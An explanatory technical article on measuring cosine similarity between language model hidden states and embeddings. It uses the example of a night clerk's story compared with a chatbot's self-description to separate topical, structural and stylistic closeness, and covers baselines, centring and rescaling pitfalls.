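# Topical and structural similarity in language model representations, and whether a text can be close to a model's self-descriptions without sharing their topic

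## What does it mean for a text to be close to a model's description of itself?

A language model converts text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes with them. Researchers treat two texts as similar when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two texts may be close because they share a subject, a style or a pattern of events, and cosine similarity alone does not show which.

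A *self-description* is a text a model generates about what it is or how it works. Chat models produce them whenever a user asks. Other texts about AI tend to be close to a self-description because they use the same words. A text on an unrelated subject might also be close to one because it describes something that works the same way, but this is less obvious. It is also unclear whether that closeness would mean the model recognises itself in the text. No published study seems to have tested either question directly, so any answer has to draw on research into related topics.

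### Five short texts

Suppose a chat model says of itself, "I keep nothing between conversations and answer from what I was trained on." Four other texts are useful to compare with this description because they vary topic and structure separately.

| Text | Same topic? | Same structure? |
|---|---|---|
| News item: A technology company plans three new data centres for its chatbot, and people in the nearby town worry about their water. | Yes | No |
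| Story: A night clerk at a hotel begins every shift remembering nothing of the one before. He deals with each guest by looking in a binder that the owners put together before they hired him. | No | Yes |
| Account of another chatbot: The assistant on a bank's website forgets each customer when the session closes. It replies from what it learned in training. | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe: Mix flour, water, salt and yeast, leave the dough overnight, and bake it in a hot oven. | No | No |

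*Topical similarity* means sharing a subject and the vocabulary that goes with it. The news item is topically similar to the self-description, although it doesn't describe anything that forgets.

Two texts have *structural similarity* if they share a pattern of relations, roles or events, whatever their subjects. In the story, the clerk corresponds to the model, his shift to the conversation, and his binder to training. The match is imperfect because the clerk can read his binder, whereas training changes a model's parameters and doesn't give it a text to consult. Whether the story still counts as structurally similar to a model's self-description depends on how detailed the shared pattern must be, and there is no agreed rule for that.

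*Stylistic similarity* means sharing register, tone and sentence form, as two brisk numbered lists do when one is about bread and the other about tax returns. It is an easily overlooked source of closeness. If the clerk's story had read "I keep nothing between shifts and answer from what is in the binder", it would have shared the first person, the sentence form and more than half its words with the self-description. Closeness between the two would then be poor evidence of shared structure.

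The word "thematic" is confusing here because different fields use it in nearly opposite senses. Psychologists call two things thematically related when they play complementary roles in one scene. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of dog and bone, in contrast to dog and wolf, which are similar in kind. In the psychologists' sense, the clerk is thematically related to his binder but not to the chatbot.

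Researchers who compare stories use "theme" differently. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to consider a story's "abstract theme", meaning its motifs and ideas without the concrete setting, along with its course of action and its outcomes. In an example from their guidelines, Anna loses her purse, cannot find it, and gets it back from Dan. In one candidate for the closest story, Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds and returns it. Under the guidelines, the ring story is closer because it has the same events, even though a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is. In this sense of the word, the clerk and the chatbot might well share a theme. People who build topic models (programs that sort the vocabulary of a large collection into subjects) also speak of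 themes, but they mean topics. The terms "topical" and "structural" avoid this confusion.

### From text to hidden states

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer gives every token a new vector, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) counts the starting vectors as layer 0, so a text of N tokens has N × (L + 1) hidden states in a model with L layers. A 14-token sentence in a 64-layer model therefore has 910 hidden states, and no single one of them is the vector for the whole sentence.

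A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds something to it. If h(n) is a token's hidden state after layer n, the rule in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is

h(n) = h(n − 1) + F(h(n − 1))

where F stands for whatever layer n computes. The last hidden state is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added along the way. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Each token has its own, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) compares it to a shared communication channel from which every component reads and to which every component writes. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, can read the streams of earlier tokens but never those of later ones. So the hidden states of "conversations" in the example can reflect "I keep nothing between" and cannot reflect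 "trained".

Each layer adds its output to a running sum instead of overwriting it, so information from an early layer can survive to the end. This also makes it reasonable to ask whether one part of the sum carries one property of the text.

### One vector for a whole text

To compare whole texts, researchers reduce each text's many vectors to one, a step called *pooling*. Last-token pooling takes the hidden state of the final token, the only token that can attend to the entire text. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each dimension. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. The best method in that study differed even between closely related tasks. Last-token pooling did best at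 detecting environmental content, and max pooling did best on social and governance content. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), last-token vectors became sharply worse at judging sentence similarity as the inputs grew longer, while mean pooling was more stable.

No single word in the night clerk's story expresses the pattern of forgetting and looking things up. An average over the story's tokens will reflect much of the hotel setting, and the final token's representation may mostly reflect the final sentence. If one way of pooling shows no closeness to the self-description, the model may still represent the shared structure in a form that the pooling obscures.

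The other common route is an *embedding model*, a network trained to turn each text into one vector, its *embedding*. Most of these are transformers too, with pooling as the last step. Developers train the network on pairs of texts that belong together, along with texts that do not, and adjust it so that the cosine within matching pairs rises relative to the others. Which texts count as similar therefore depends on the pairs they choose. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, points out that a model trained to bring paraphrases together will not necessarily put a question near its correct long answer. Likewise, an embedding model may not put the clerk near the chatbot unless its training rewarded matches of that kind.

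### Two spaces, two kinds of closeness

An embedding model's vectors and a chat model's hidden states belong to different spaces, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Even two embedding models can represent the same text with very different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same texts to five embedding models and compared each pair of models by the cosine between their vectors for the same text. The cosine was about zero (between −0.03 and 0.04) for seven of the ten pairs, and 0.38 to 0.68 for the other three, whose models all derive from an older network, BERT.

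This may matter less than it seems. Jha and colleagues also trained a translator between the spaces without showing it any matched examples. On texts like those it was trained on, the translated vectors had average cosines of 0.74 to 0.92 with their targets. Two embedding models can therefore use different coordinates but arrange texts in much the same way, so texts that are neighbours in one may well be neighbours in the other. But the conjecture behind the work covers networks that share a training objective. Chat models are trained to predict text, while embedding models are trained to place matching pairs close together, and Jha and colleagues did not test any chat models.

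In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026) compared an embedding model with the chat model it was built from. They ranked search results by matching the final-layer hidden states of individual tokens by cosine similarity. On image retrieval, the embedding model put the right item first 61.2% of the time and the chat model 15.6%. On pages of visual documents, the embedding model scored 68.7 and the chat model 7.9 on a 100-point ranking score. Further training was therefore enough to change how well cosine similarity between hidden states ranked search results. These tests used images and document pages, not pairs of plain texts, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

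An embedding model processes a chat model's self-description like any other text about a chatbot. If the self-description lies near the clerk's story in the embedding space, that reflects the two texts and the embedding model's training. To find out whether the chat model represents the story as anything like a description of itself, we would need to examine the chat model's own hidden states.

### Directions, probes and steering

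A *direction* is a vector of length one in a model's representation space along which some property varies, such as how formal a text is. The simplest way to look for one is *difference-in-means*, in which researchers average the hidden states for texts that have the property, subtract the average for texts that lack it, and scale the result to length one. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To investigate whether it does, researchers use *steering*. They add a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, h′ = h + αd, and observe how the output changes.

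In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) collected hidden states while a chat model judged its own texts and texts written by people. They used the difference between the average hidden states for the two groups as a direction. At the right layer and strength, adding this direction made the model claim authorship regardless of who had written the text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship.

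The weakness of difference-in-means is that it picks up everything on which the two sets of texts differ on average. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, compared hidden states for the word "glint" when a model was reporting on its own processing and when it was describing light on a lake at sunrise. Within each group the states had average cosines of 0.96 and 0.97. Between the groups the average was 0.53. That is a clear separation, but the groups differ in topic as well as in whether the model is talking about itself, and the subtraction alone cannot separate the two. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, avoided the problem by keeping the words identical and changing only the label that says whose message they are. (They call this set-up a "probe", though it is not a classifier.)

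### Four things "self" can mean

The bread recipe helps distinguish four ideas that the literature groups under "self". If the model composed the recipe, it is the model's *own writing*. If a program copies a recipe from a cookbook into the conversation under the assistant's label, the recipe is in the model's *own turn*, even though the model did not write it. A plain, helpful recipe also fits the model's *default persona*, the assistant character that a chat model plays unless told to play another. A *self-description* describes what the model is, which the recipe does not do in any of these cases.

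In studies of *self-recognition*, researchers test whether a model can tell its own writing from other people's. Ackerman and Panickssery used news summaries and continuations of existing passages, taking care to separate a model's knowledge of its own style from the ability to notice that two sets of texts differ. Success on such a task depends on how a text reads. A person might have written the clerk's story in any style, so it would have to be close to a model's self-description because of what it describes.

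Evidence about a model's own turns bears even less directly on its descriptions of itself. Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions without a first or second person, and the model under test need not have generated them. In 13 of 25 models, the hidden states differed when a message carried the assistant's label, a difference the researchers call a *self-index*. Only seven of those 13 also identified the message as their own when asked who had written it, so even within this one sense of "self", a model can have a self-index without claiming authorship.

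A model's long self-examination may lie further from its default persona than a bread recipe does, even though the assistant usually answers when a user asks what the model is. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its default character. The direction is the average hidden state for the ordinary assistant minus the average over many role-played characters. Coding questions and how-to requests kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations that pressed them to reflect on their own processes moved them away from it.

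Self-descriptions are also easy to change. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several accounts of what "I" refers to, including the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and the single running process. They then told each model that an identical copy was running elsewhere and asked whether it was that copy. Before this training, the models said yes in fewer than 1% of answers. Models trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70%, and models trained to identify with one running process never did. These results concern the models' answers rather than their hidden states, but they show that a self-description can depend on a modest amount of training data. A text close to a model's self-description is therefore close to a learned account, which may not accurately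 describe how the model works.

They also complicate the running example. "I keep nothing between conversations" presupposes an "I" that exists before and after the gap, which suits a model that identifies with its weights. For a model that identifies with one running process, no "I" remains after the gap to have forgotten anything, so a story with the same structure would have a different clerk every night, each working from the same binder.

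## How is closeness measured, and what can the number hide?

The maximum cosine is 1, and in some current models two unrelated questions score above 0.95. A cosine of 0.95 between the night clerk's story and the chatbot's self-description would therefore not show by itself that the two are unusually close. We can interpret a cosine only if we know what other pairs of texts score in the same model at the same layer. It also helps to know which parts of the vectors produced it.

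### Cosine, dot product and distance

To find the *dot product* of two vectors u and v, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u·u. *Euclidean distance* is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖u − v‖.

Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the dot product can disagree about which of two vectors is closer to a third. For example, u = (3,4) is closer to (6,8) by cosine but closer to (4,3) by distance. The vector (6,8) has the same direction as u and twice its length, so the cosine is 1 and the distance is 5. The vector (4,3) points in a slightly different direction, so the cosine is 0.96, but the distance is only 1.41. The dot products are 50 and 24, so here the dot product agrees with the cosine, partly because it increases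 with length.

If every vector has length one, the dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance all rank neighbours identically. The dot product then equals the cosine, and *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives the short proof that 1 − cos(u, v) is half the squared distance. The choice that matters is therefore whether to discard length. The usual reason for discarding it is that the length of a word's vector reflects the word's importance, while the direction reflects its meaning. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) repeats this reason.

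### The component that all texts share

The vectors (10,1,0) and (10,0,1) have a dot product of 100 and lengths of √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. The dot product comes entirely from the first coordinate, which is the same in both. Subtracting the shared part, (10,0,0), leaves (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), whose cosine is 0. If every vector in a space has that large first coordinate, a cosine of 0.99 is not evidence that these two are especially similar.

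Hidden states often point in similar directions, a property researchers call *anisotropy*. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) defines a layer's anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens, a definition Ethayarajh proposed in 2019. Ethayarajh had found that in the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction.

Explanations have changed since then. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces the history for token embeddings, the vectors a model stores for the items in its vocabulary. In 2019 researchers thought that these vectors occupied a narrow cone. By 2021 others had shown that they spread out almost evenly around their own centre, which lies away from the origin. Work from 2025 attributed this shift to the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a standard training algorithm, uses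 to scale its updates. That explanation concerns token embeddings and may not account for the whole shift in hidden states.

The shift matters more when it is large relative to the spread of the vectors. Suppose each hidden state is a common vector plus a remainder r times as long, and the remainders are perpendicular to the common vector and to one another. Any two hidden states then have a cosine of 1/(1 + r²). The example above has r = 0.1. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the corresponding ratio for the averaged vectors of individual vocabulary items. In GPT-2 it was around 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last, which would give cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92 under this simplified formula. In the deeper layers of the newer Gemma-2, it settled at 0.6 to 0.7.

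Newer and larger models have not outgrown the problem. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, needed to know whether a question in mixed languages lay closer to its English version or to its translation. They first measured the background by averaging the hidden states over each question's tokens and taking the mean cosine μ between unrelated English questions. Then they rescaled every cosine s to

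(s − μ) / (1 − μ)

so that identical directions score 1 and an average unrelated pair scores 0. The last column of the table applies this formula to a raw cosine of 0.95.

| Model | Mean cosine of unrelated questions | Rescaled value of a raw 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.98 | −1.39 |

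In the last model, two texts with a cosine of 0.95 are further apart than two random questions are on average. The column uses one average per model, whereas Park and colleagues apply a separate baseline at each layer. These baselines may also partly reflect style, since the questions were all short, factual and in English. A story and a self-description differ more in form, so an unrelated pair of that kind might have a lower baseline.

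The baseline also depends on the layer and the pooling method. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the cosine between random words in Llama models jumps at the second layer and then falls. But in StarEncoder, a model trained on program code, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that random pairs had a cosine above 0.94 at every layer. The pooling method makes an extreme difference in Mamba, which carries a single running state through the text instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 between the final states and 0.453 between the averaged token outputs of the same model.

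*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports a similar problem with dedicated embedding models. Each model's cosine scores fall within a different narrow range, so the same threshold can accept most pairs with one model and few with another. Tacheny fits an increasing function for each model that converts its cosines to a scale of human similarity ratings. After this calibration, the six models in the study gave similar scores to new pairs, though the scale shifted on datasets that people had rated differently.

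### Rescaling the score or moving the origin

Calibration and the formula above make scores easier to compare, but they don't change the order of the pairs within a layer. *Centring*, which means subtracting the average vector before taking cosines, can change that order. For example, a third vector, (10,3,0), has a cosine of 0.98 with (10,1,0), slightly less than the 0.99 between the earlier two vectors, (10,1,0) and (10,0,1), so it seems the worse match. Subtracting (10,0,0) turns (10,3,0) into (0,3,0) and (10,1,0) into (0,1,0). These point in the same direction, so their cosine rises to 1, while the cosine between the earlier two falls to 0.

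Centring also makes the result independent of where the origin lies. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that adding the same vector to every hidden state changes ordinary cosines but leaves centred ones unchanged.

The result depends on which texts supply the average. Subtracting an average over encyclopaedia articles removes what those articles have in common, but two texts about chatbots will still share their topic. Averaging over texts about chatbots instead removes much of that topic. This is better for finding texts that are close without sharing a subject, but it also removes any structure that most descriptions of chatbots have in common, perhaps including the forgetting and looking-up that the clerk's story was supposed to match.

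### Dominant dimensions and common words

A large shared component can be concentrated in a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. In the final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the mean over the others was about −0.08.

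A coordinate that is large but nearly constant adds about the same amount to every cosine, and centring removes it. A coordinate that varies widely is a bigger problem because it determines which pairs score as close. To test for this, the researchers deleted the top coordinate and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the rest explained. The remaining coordinates explained 2.8% in the final layer of XLNet and 4.6% in the next-to-last layer of BERT. In the final layer of GPT-2 they explained 82%, but deleting three coordinates reduced this to 23%.

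Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the predicted words changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have the largest effect on the predictions, but they correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Two texts might therefore have come out as close in a layer with such coordinates because of their layout.

The remedy in that study was *standardisation*, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that no coordinate outweighs the others merely because of its scale. Cosines then agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity. *Whitening* also removes correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates both track formality, standardisation still counts formality twice, and whitening corrects this. It multiplies the centred vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance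 matrix. For 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so estimating it reliably takes many texts. Whitening can also amplify noise, because it gives directions in which texts hardly differ the same weight as directions in which they differ greatly.

The recent measurements show that the shared component persists in current models, but not how many coordinates account for it. The finding that one to five coordinates dominate is therefore established only for the models of 2021.

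Word frequency also distorts cosine similarity, as Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) described in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They took pairs of sentences that share a word, used either in the same sense or in different senses, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They compared BERT's vectors for the word in the two sentences and counted a cosine above a tuned threshold of 0.8 as "same meaning". In the tenth of the examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, while the cosine test counted 25%.

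Zhou and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because a frequent word's vectors spread over a larger region from one context to another, so fewer of them fall within a fixed angle of a given vector. The correlation between log frequency and the radius of that region was 0.62. Adding frequency to a model that predicted human ratings from the cosine alone raised the share of variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so a simple correction may not fix the bias. The study covered single words in one older model, and pooling over a whole text might or might not weaken the effect.

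### Rescaling that changes the cosine but not the predictions

The faults described so far concern how vectors are distributed. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise the more basic objection that the cosine has no fixed value for some models.

Their case is a recommender system that stores a vector for each user and each item and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product. Two items with the vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) have a cosine of 0. A user with the vector (2,1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with them, so the system recommends the first item. Stretching the first axis of every item vector by 3 and shrinking the first axis of every user vector by 3 changes the items to (3,1) and (3,−1) and the user to (2/3,1). Every user's dot products stay the same, so the recommendations do too, but the cosine between the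 items is now 0.8. Shrinking the item axis and stretching the user axis by 3 instead would have given −0.8.

These versions all make the same predictions. Whether training favours one depends on the penalty that developers use to keep the numbers in the user and item matrices small. If the penalty depends only on the product of the two matrices, all rescaled versions are equally good solutions. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that gave every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are also the best measure of meaning.

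Bouhsine replies that the problem is a mismatch between training and measurement. Keeping the vectors at length one during training rules out uneven stretching, which would change their lengths. Normalising afterwards is too late, because the stretch has already changed the directions. This is a good defence of most dedicated embedding models, whose developers train them on cosines, but it doesn't apply to a chat model's hidden states, which nobody trained to have meaningful angles.

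### Where the objection reaches transformers

Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they analysed only linear models. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changed the coordinates of a hidden layer in two small image classifiers and applied the inverse change to the next layer, which left the predictions the same. In the simpler network, cosine similarities changed by 0.13 on average. Of the images that appeared among an example's ten nearest neighbours before or after the change, about 72% appeared in both lists.

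A transformer's residual stream is harder to stretch without changing the model's output, because each block normalises the vectors it reads. In the common variant called RMSNorm, the block divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the *gain*. Stretching one axis of the residual stream would change that size by a different proportion for each token, and no fixed change to the later weights could cancel this. A rotation doesn't change the size, so *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing models, can rotate the residual stream without changing the output after merging the gains into neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay in place and distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the output are those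 that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

All of these changes preserve cosines, so the stretching argument does not apply to the residual stream. But Sweeney's theorem only concerns changes of coordinates within a given design, so it does not rule out a quite different set of weights that computes the same function with different angles.

The objection does apply elsewhere in the network. Attention compares a *query* vector from one token with *key* vectors from others by their dot products, much as the recommender compares users with items. Yao and colleagues show that one can transform the queries by almost any invertible matrix, apply the matching inverse to the keys, and leave the model's output unchanged. The common method of encoding word order in queries and keys allows fewer of these transformations, but still allows some. The angle between two queries therefore depends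 on which of these equivalent versions of the model is measured.

A model's final vectors can also be rescaled without changing its output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of the next token y after a context x as proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x)·γ(y) is the dot product of the final vector for the context and an output vector for the token. Multiplying one gain of the last normalisation by 3 and dividing the matching coordinate of every output vector by 3 leaves all the probabilities the same but changes the cosines between contexts. This works if the model, unlike some, does not reuse its output vectors as input vectors. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows more generally that, under a condition on how varied the vectors are, two models of this form with identical output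 probabilities have final vectors that differ by an invertible linear map, which need not preserve angles.

For the clerk and the chatbot, it would be safer to take hidden states from the residual stream before the final normalisation, because their cosine is then protected against the kind of stretching seen in the recommender. The shared component can still make up most of that cosine, so the hidden states still need to be centred.

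### Which axes make two texts close

A cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, so we can check which coordinates contribute most to it. The original coordinates are seldom informative, because a single coordinate rarely has a recognisable meaning. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore first transform the vectors by *independent component analysis* (ICA), which centres and whitens them, then rotates them to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. Only a few words tend to have large values on each resulting axis, and the researchers name the axis after those words.

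The main example uses GloVe, an older set of 300-dimensional word vectors. After the transformation, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. Their values on an axis labelled "spectrum" are 0.535 and 0.554, and the product of these, 0.296, makes up about three-fifths of the cosine. The next largest contributions are 0.030 from "chemistry" and 0.022 from "function words". "Ultraviolet" is close to "spacecraft" for a different reason. Their cosine is 0.260, of which 0.155 comes from an axis labelled "space".

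Yamagiwa and colleagues test which contributions exceed chance by deriving the distribution of such products for unrelated vectors and correcting for testing 300 axes at once. For the first pair, the "spectrum" and "chemistry" axes are significant at the 5% level, and "function words" falls just short.

Breaking down the closeness between the clerk's story and the self-description in the same way would be far more useful than reporting a single cosine. If the largest contributions came from axes for first-person narration or short declarative sentences, the closeness would be stylistic. A large contribution from an axis for memory loss would be more interesting, though forgetting is arguably itself a topic. The structure the two texts share is a relation between several things, so it may not correspond to any one axis.

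The method has so far been applied to an easier case, vectors for words. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched more than 100 axes across GloVe and four small language models, which suggests that the axes are not an accident of one training run. But the labels depend on interpreting each axis's top words, and the method decomposes the cosine of the whitened vectors, which can differ from the cosine of the original vectors.

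### Projection onto a direction, and what counts as perpendicular

One can also compare each text with a direction, such as a difference-in-means direction for formality, rather than with another text. The *projection* of a hidden state h onto a direction d of length one is the dot product h·d, which equals ‖h‖ cos(h, d). It measures only how far h extends along d. The vectors (3,4) and (3,−4) both have a projection of 3 onto (1,0), although the cosine between them is −0.28. Two texts can therefore be equally formal by this measure and still have very different hidden states.

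Researchers also compare directions with one another, and the method used to find each direction affects the comparison. Yao and colleagues note that if the coordinates of the hidden states are stretched, a difference-in-means direction stretches with them, while a probe's weights must shrink correspondingly to produce the same outputs. The cosine between the two therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even though neither method requires a particular choice.

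In high dimensions, most pairs of directions have a cosine near 0, so a value near 0 is not evidence that two properties are unrelated. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical coordinate of a random unit vector has a size of about 1/√d. The cosine between two unit vectors is the coordinate of one along the other, so for random vectors it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. That standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model. At that width, a cosine of 0.1 is small, but it is more than six standard deviations from the mean for random vectors.

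A cosine of 0.1 does not show that two texts are meaningfully similar, because hidden states are far from random. The unrelated questions had cosines of 0.79 to 0.98, so almost any two texts would seem very close against the random baseline. The baseline has to come from real texts similar in length and kind to the ones under study, passed through the same model and pooled at the same layer.

Cosines between directions also need a realistic baseline. Difference-in-means removes any component that both groups of texts share equally, so that component does not inflate the cosines. But texts vary much more along some directions than others, and differences computed from two unrelated properties may both point partly along those directions. One could estimate this effect by repeatedly splitting a collection of texts at random, computing a direction from each split, and measuring the cosines between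 these directions.

### Measures that compare whole spaces

Two other methods often appear alongside cosine similarity, but they compare models rather than individual texts. *Representational similarity analysis* computes the similarity of every pair in a set of texts, once in each of two models. For the five example texts this gives ten numbers per model, and the result is the correlation between the two lists. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares two tables of similarities over the same examples, using centred vectors, and its usual form gives a score from 0 to 1. As Cain explains, CKA compares patterns of similarity because there is no reason to expect the coordinates of two networks to match.

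This makes such methods suitable for comparing how a chat model and an embedding model arrange texts. A high score would not show whether the clerk's story lies near the self-description, because it summarises all the pairs. The score could be high whether both models place the story near the self-description or both place it with other stories about hotels.

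## Do embeddings group words and sentences by topic, by form or by relations?

The cosine similarity between two texts can be high, even against a realistic baseline, without showing what they have in common. Researchers first encountered this problem with single words. They found that the kind of similarity that makes two word vectors close depends largely on what the training procedure counts as a word's context.

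### Words from one scene and words of one kind

"Dog" and "bone" are *related*, while "dog" and "wolf" are *similar in kind* and can often replace each other in a sentence. Many datasets don't separate relatedness from similarity. Xiao and colleagues give the example of "hot" and "cold", which count as related in some datasets because they occur in similar contexts, although they don't play complementary roles in a scene.

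Word2Vec, a method from 2013, learns a vector for each word by predicting the words within a window around it. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. If the window spans a whole document, "clerk" tends to end up near "lobby" and "luggage", because all three occur in texts about hotels.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg replaced the window of neighbouring words with only the words that a parser links to the target word, along with the type of link. One context for "clerk" might then be "subject of *answers*", which it shares with "nurse" and perhaps with "chatbot". *Using dependency parsing for few-shot learning in distributional semantics* (2022) gives the example of "Rome" and "Florence", which such a model places close together. According to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), these contexts group words that can fill the same role in a sentence,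 such as colours or verbs of movement, but also words that share an inflection, so closeness in such a model reflects grammatical form as well as function.

Later comparisons mostly support the contrast, and *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) still takes it as a starting point. In *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016), the widest windows did best on a test of topical relatedness. Scores fell as the window narrowed, and grammatical contexts did much worse. Grammatical contexts did best on two tests of similarity in function.

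The effect of window width alone is less certain. In *Functional Distributional Semantics* (2016), widening Word2Vec's window from two words to ten raised its relatedness score from 0.34 to 0.46, as expected. But *SimLex-999* (2014), which introduced a test of similarity in kind, found less support for the idea that narrow windows capture this similarity better. Latent semantic analysis, an older method, did slightly better with a ten-word window than with a two-word one.

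### Scoring both at once

Xiao and colleagues built a scorer that rates a pair of words for similarity in kind and for relatedness. Three language models rated 71,346 pairs on both scales. A small network then learned to predict the average ratings from the two words' embeddings and from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds.

On 659 word pairs rated by people, the scorer's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.67 for similarity and 0.51 for relatedness. The plain cosine from the same embedding model reached only 0.35 and 0.18, so for single words, the cosine of a modern embedding model is a poor guide to similarity or relatedness. WordNet alone reached 0.62 for similarity, so it may account for much of the scorer's success there.

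The researchers applied the scorer to 17 topic models on nine collections of documents. For each topic, they took the ten most prominent words and averaged the scores of all 45 pairs. Models that count which words occur together tended to group related words. Models that cluster embeddings tended more towards grouping similar words, unless they also contained a counting step.

Xiao and colleagues then tested whether these scores predicted performance on three tasks. *Event monitoring* means sorting incoming documents into categories, and *category retrieval* means finding other documents from the same category. *Synonym-aware retrieval* means returning the same documents for words such as "increase" and "rise". The table shows the share of the variation in performance that each score accounts for, after allowing for differences between collections. The gap is standardised similarity minus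 standardised relatedness.

| Task | Similarity alone | Relatedness alone | Gap | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event monitoring | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | Relatedness |
| Category retrieval | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.64 | Relatedness |
| Synonym-aware retrieval | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.77 | Similarity |

When the regression included both scores, their coefficients had opposite signs on every task. At a given level of relatedness, higher similarity went with worse event monitoring. Xiao and colleagues suggest that words of one kind can come from several different scenes, which makes the event less clear. They chose the tasks expecting this pattern, and the regressions use at most 46 combinations of model and collection. Still, a space that groups documents well by subject can be bad at finding things that play the same role.

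### What an average over words preserves

Averaging the vectors of a document's words produces a vector for the whole document, and under some assumptions one can prove what that vector contains. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) assumes that a collection of documents has K topics, each of which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. A document mixes the topics in proportions θ₁ to θ_K, and each of its words is drawn independently from that mixture, so word order carries no information.

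For any two words v and u, let

R(v, u) = P(v, u) / (P(v) P(u))

where P(v, u) is the probability of drawing both from the same document. R is 1 if the words occur independently and larger if they tend to occur together. Freyaldenhoven proves that K − 1 coordinates per word are enough to reproduce the whole table of R − 1 exactly as dot products. In any embedding that does so, words with proportional probabilities across topics have identical vectors. If "lobby" is twice as common as "concierge" in every topic, the two words get the same vector.

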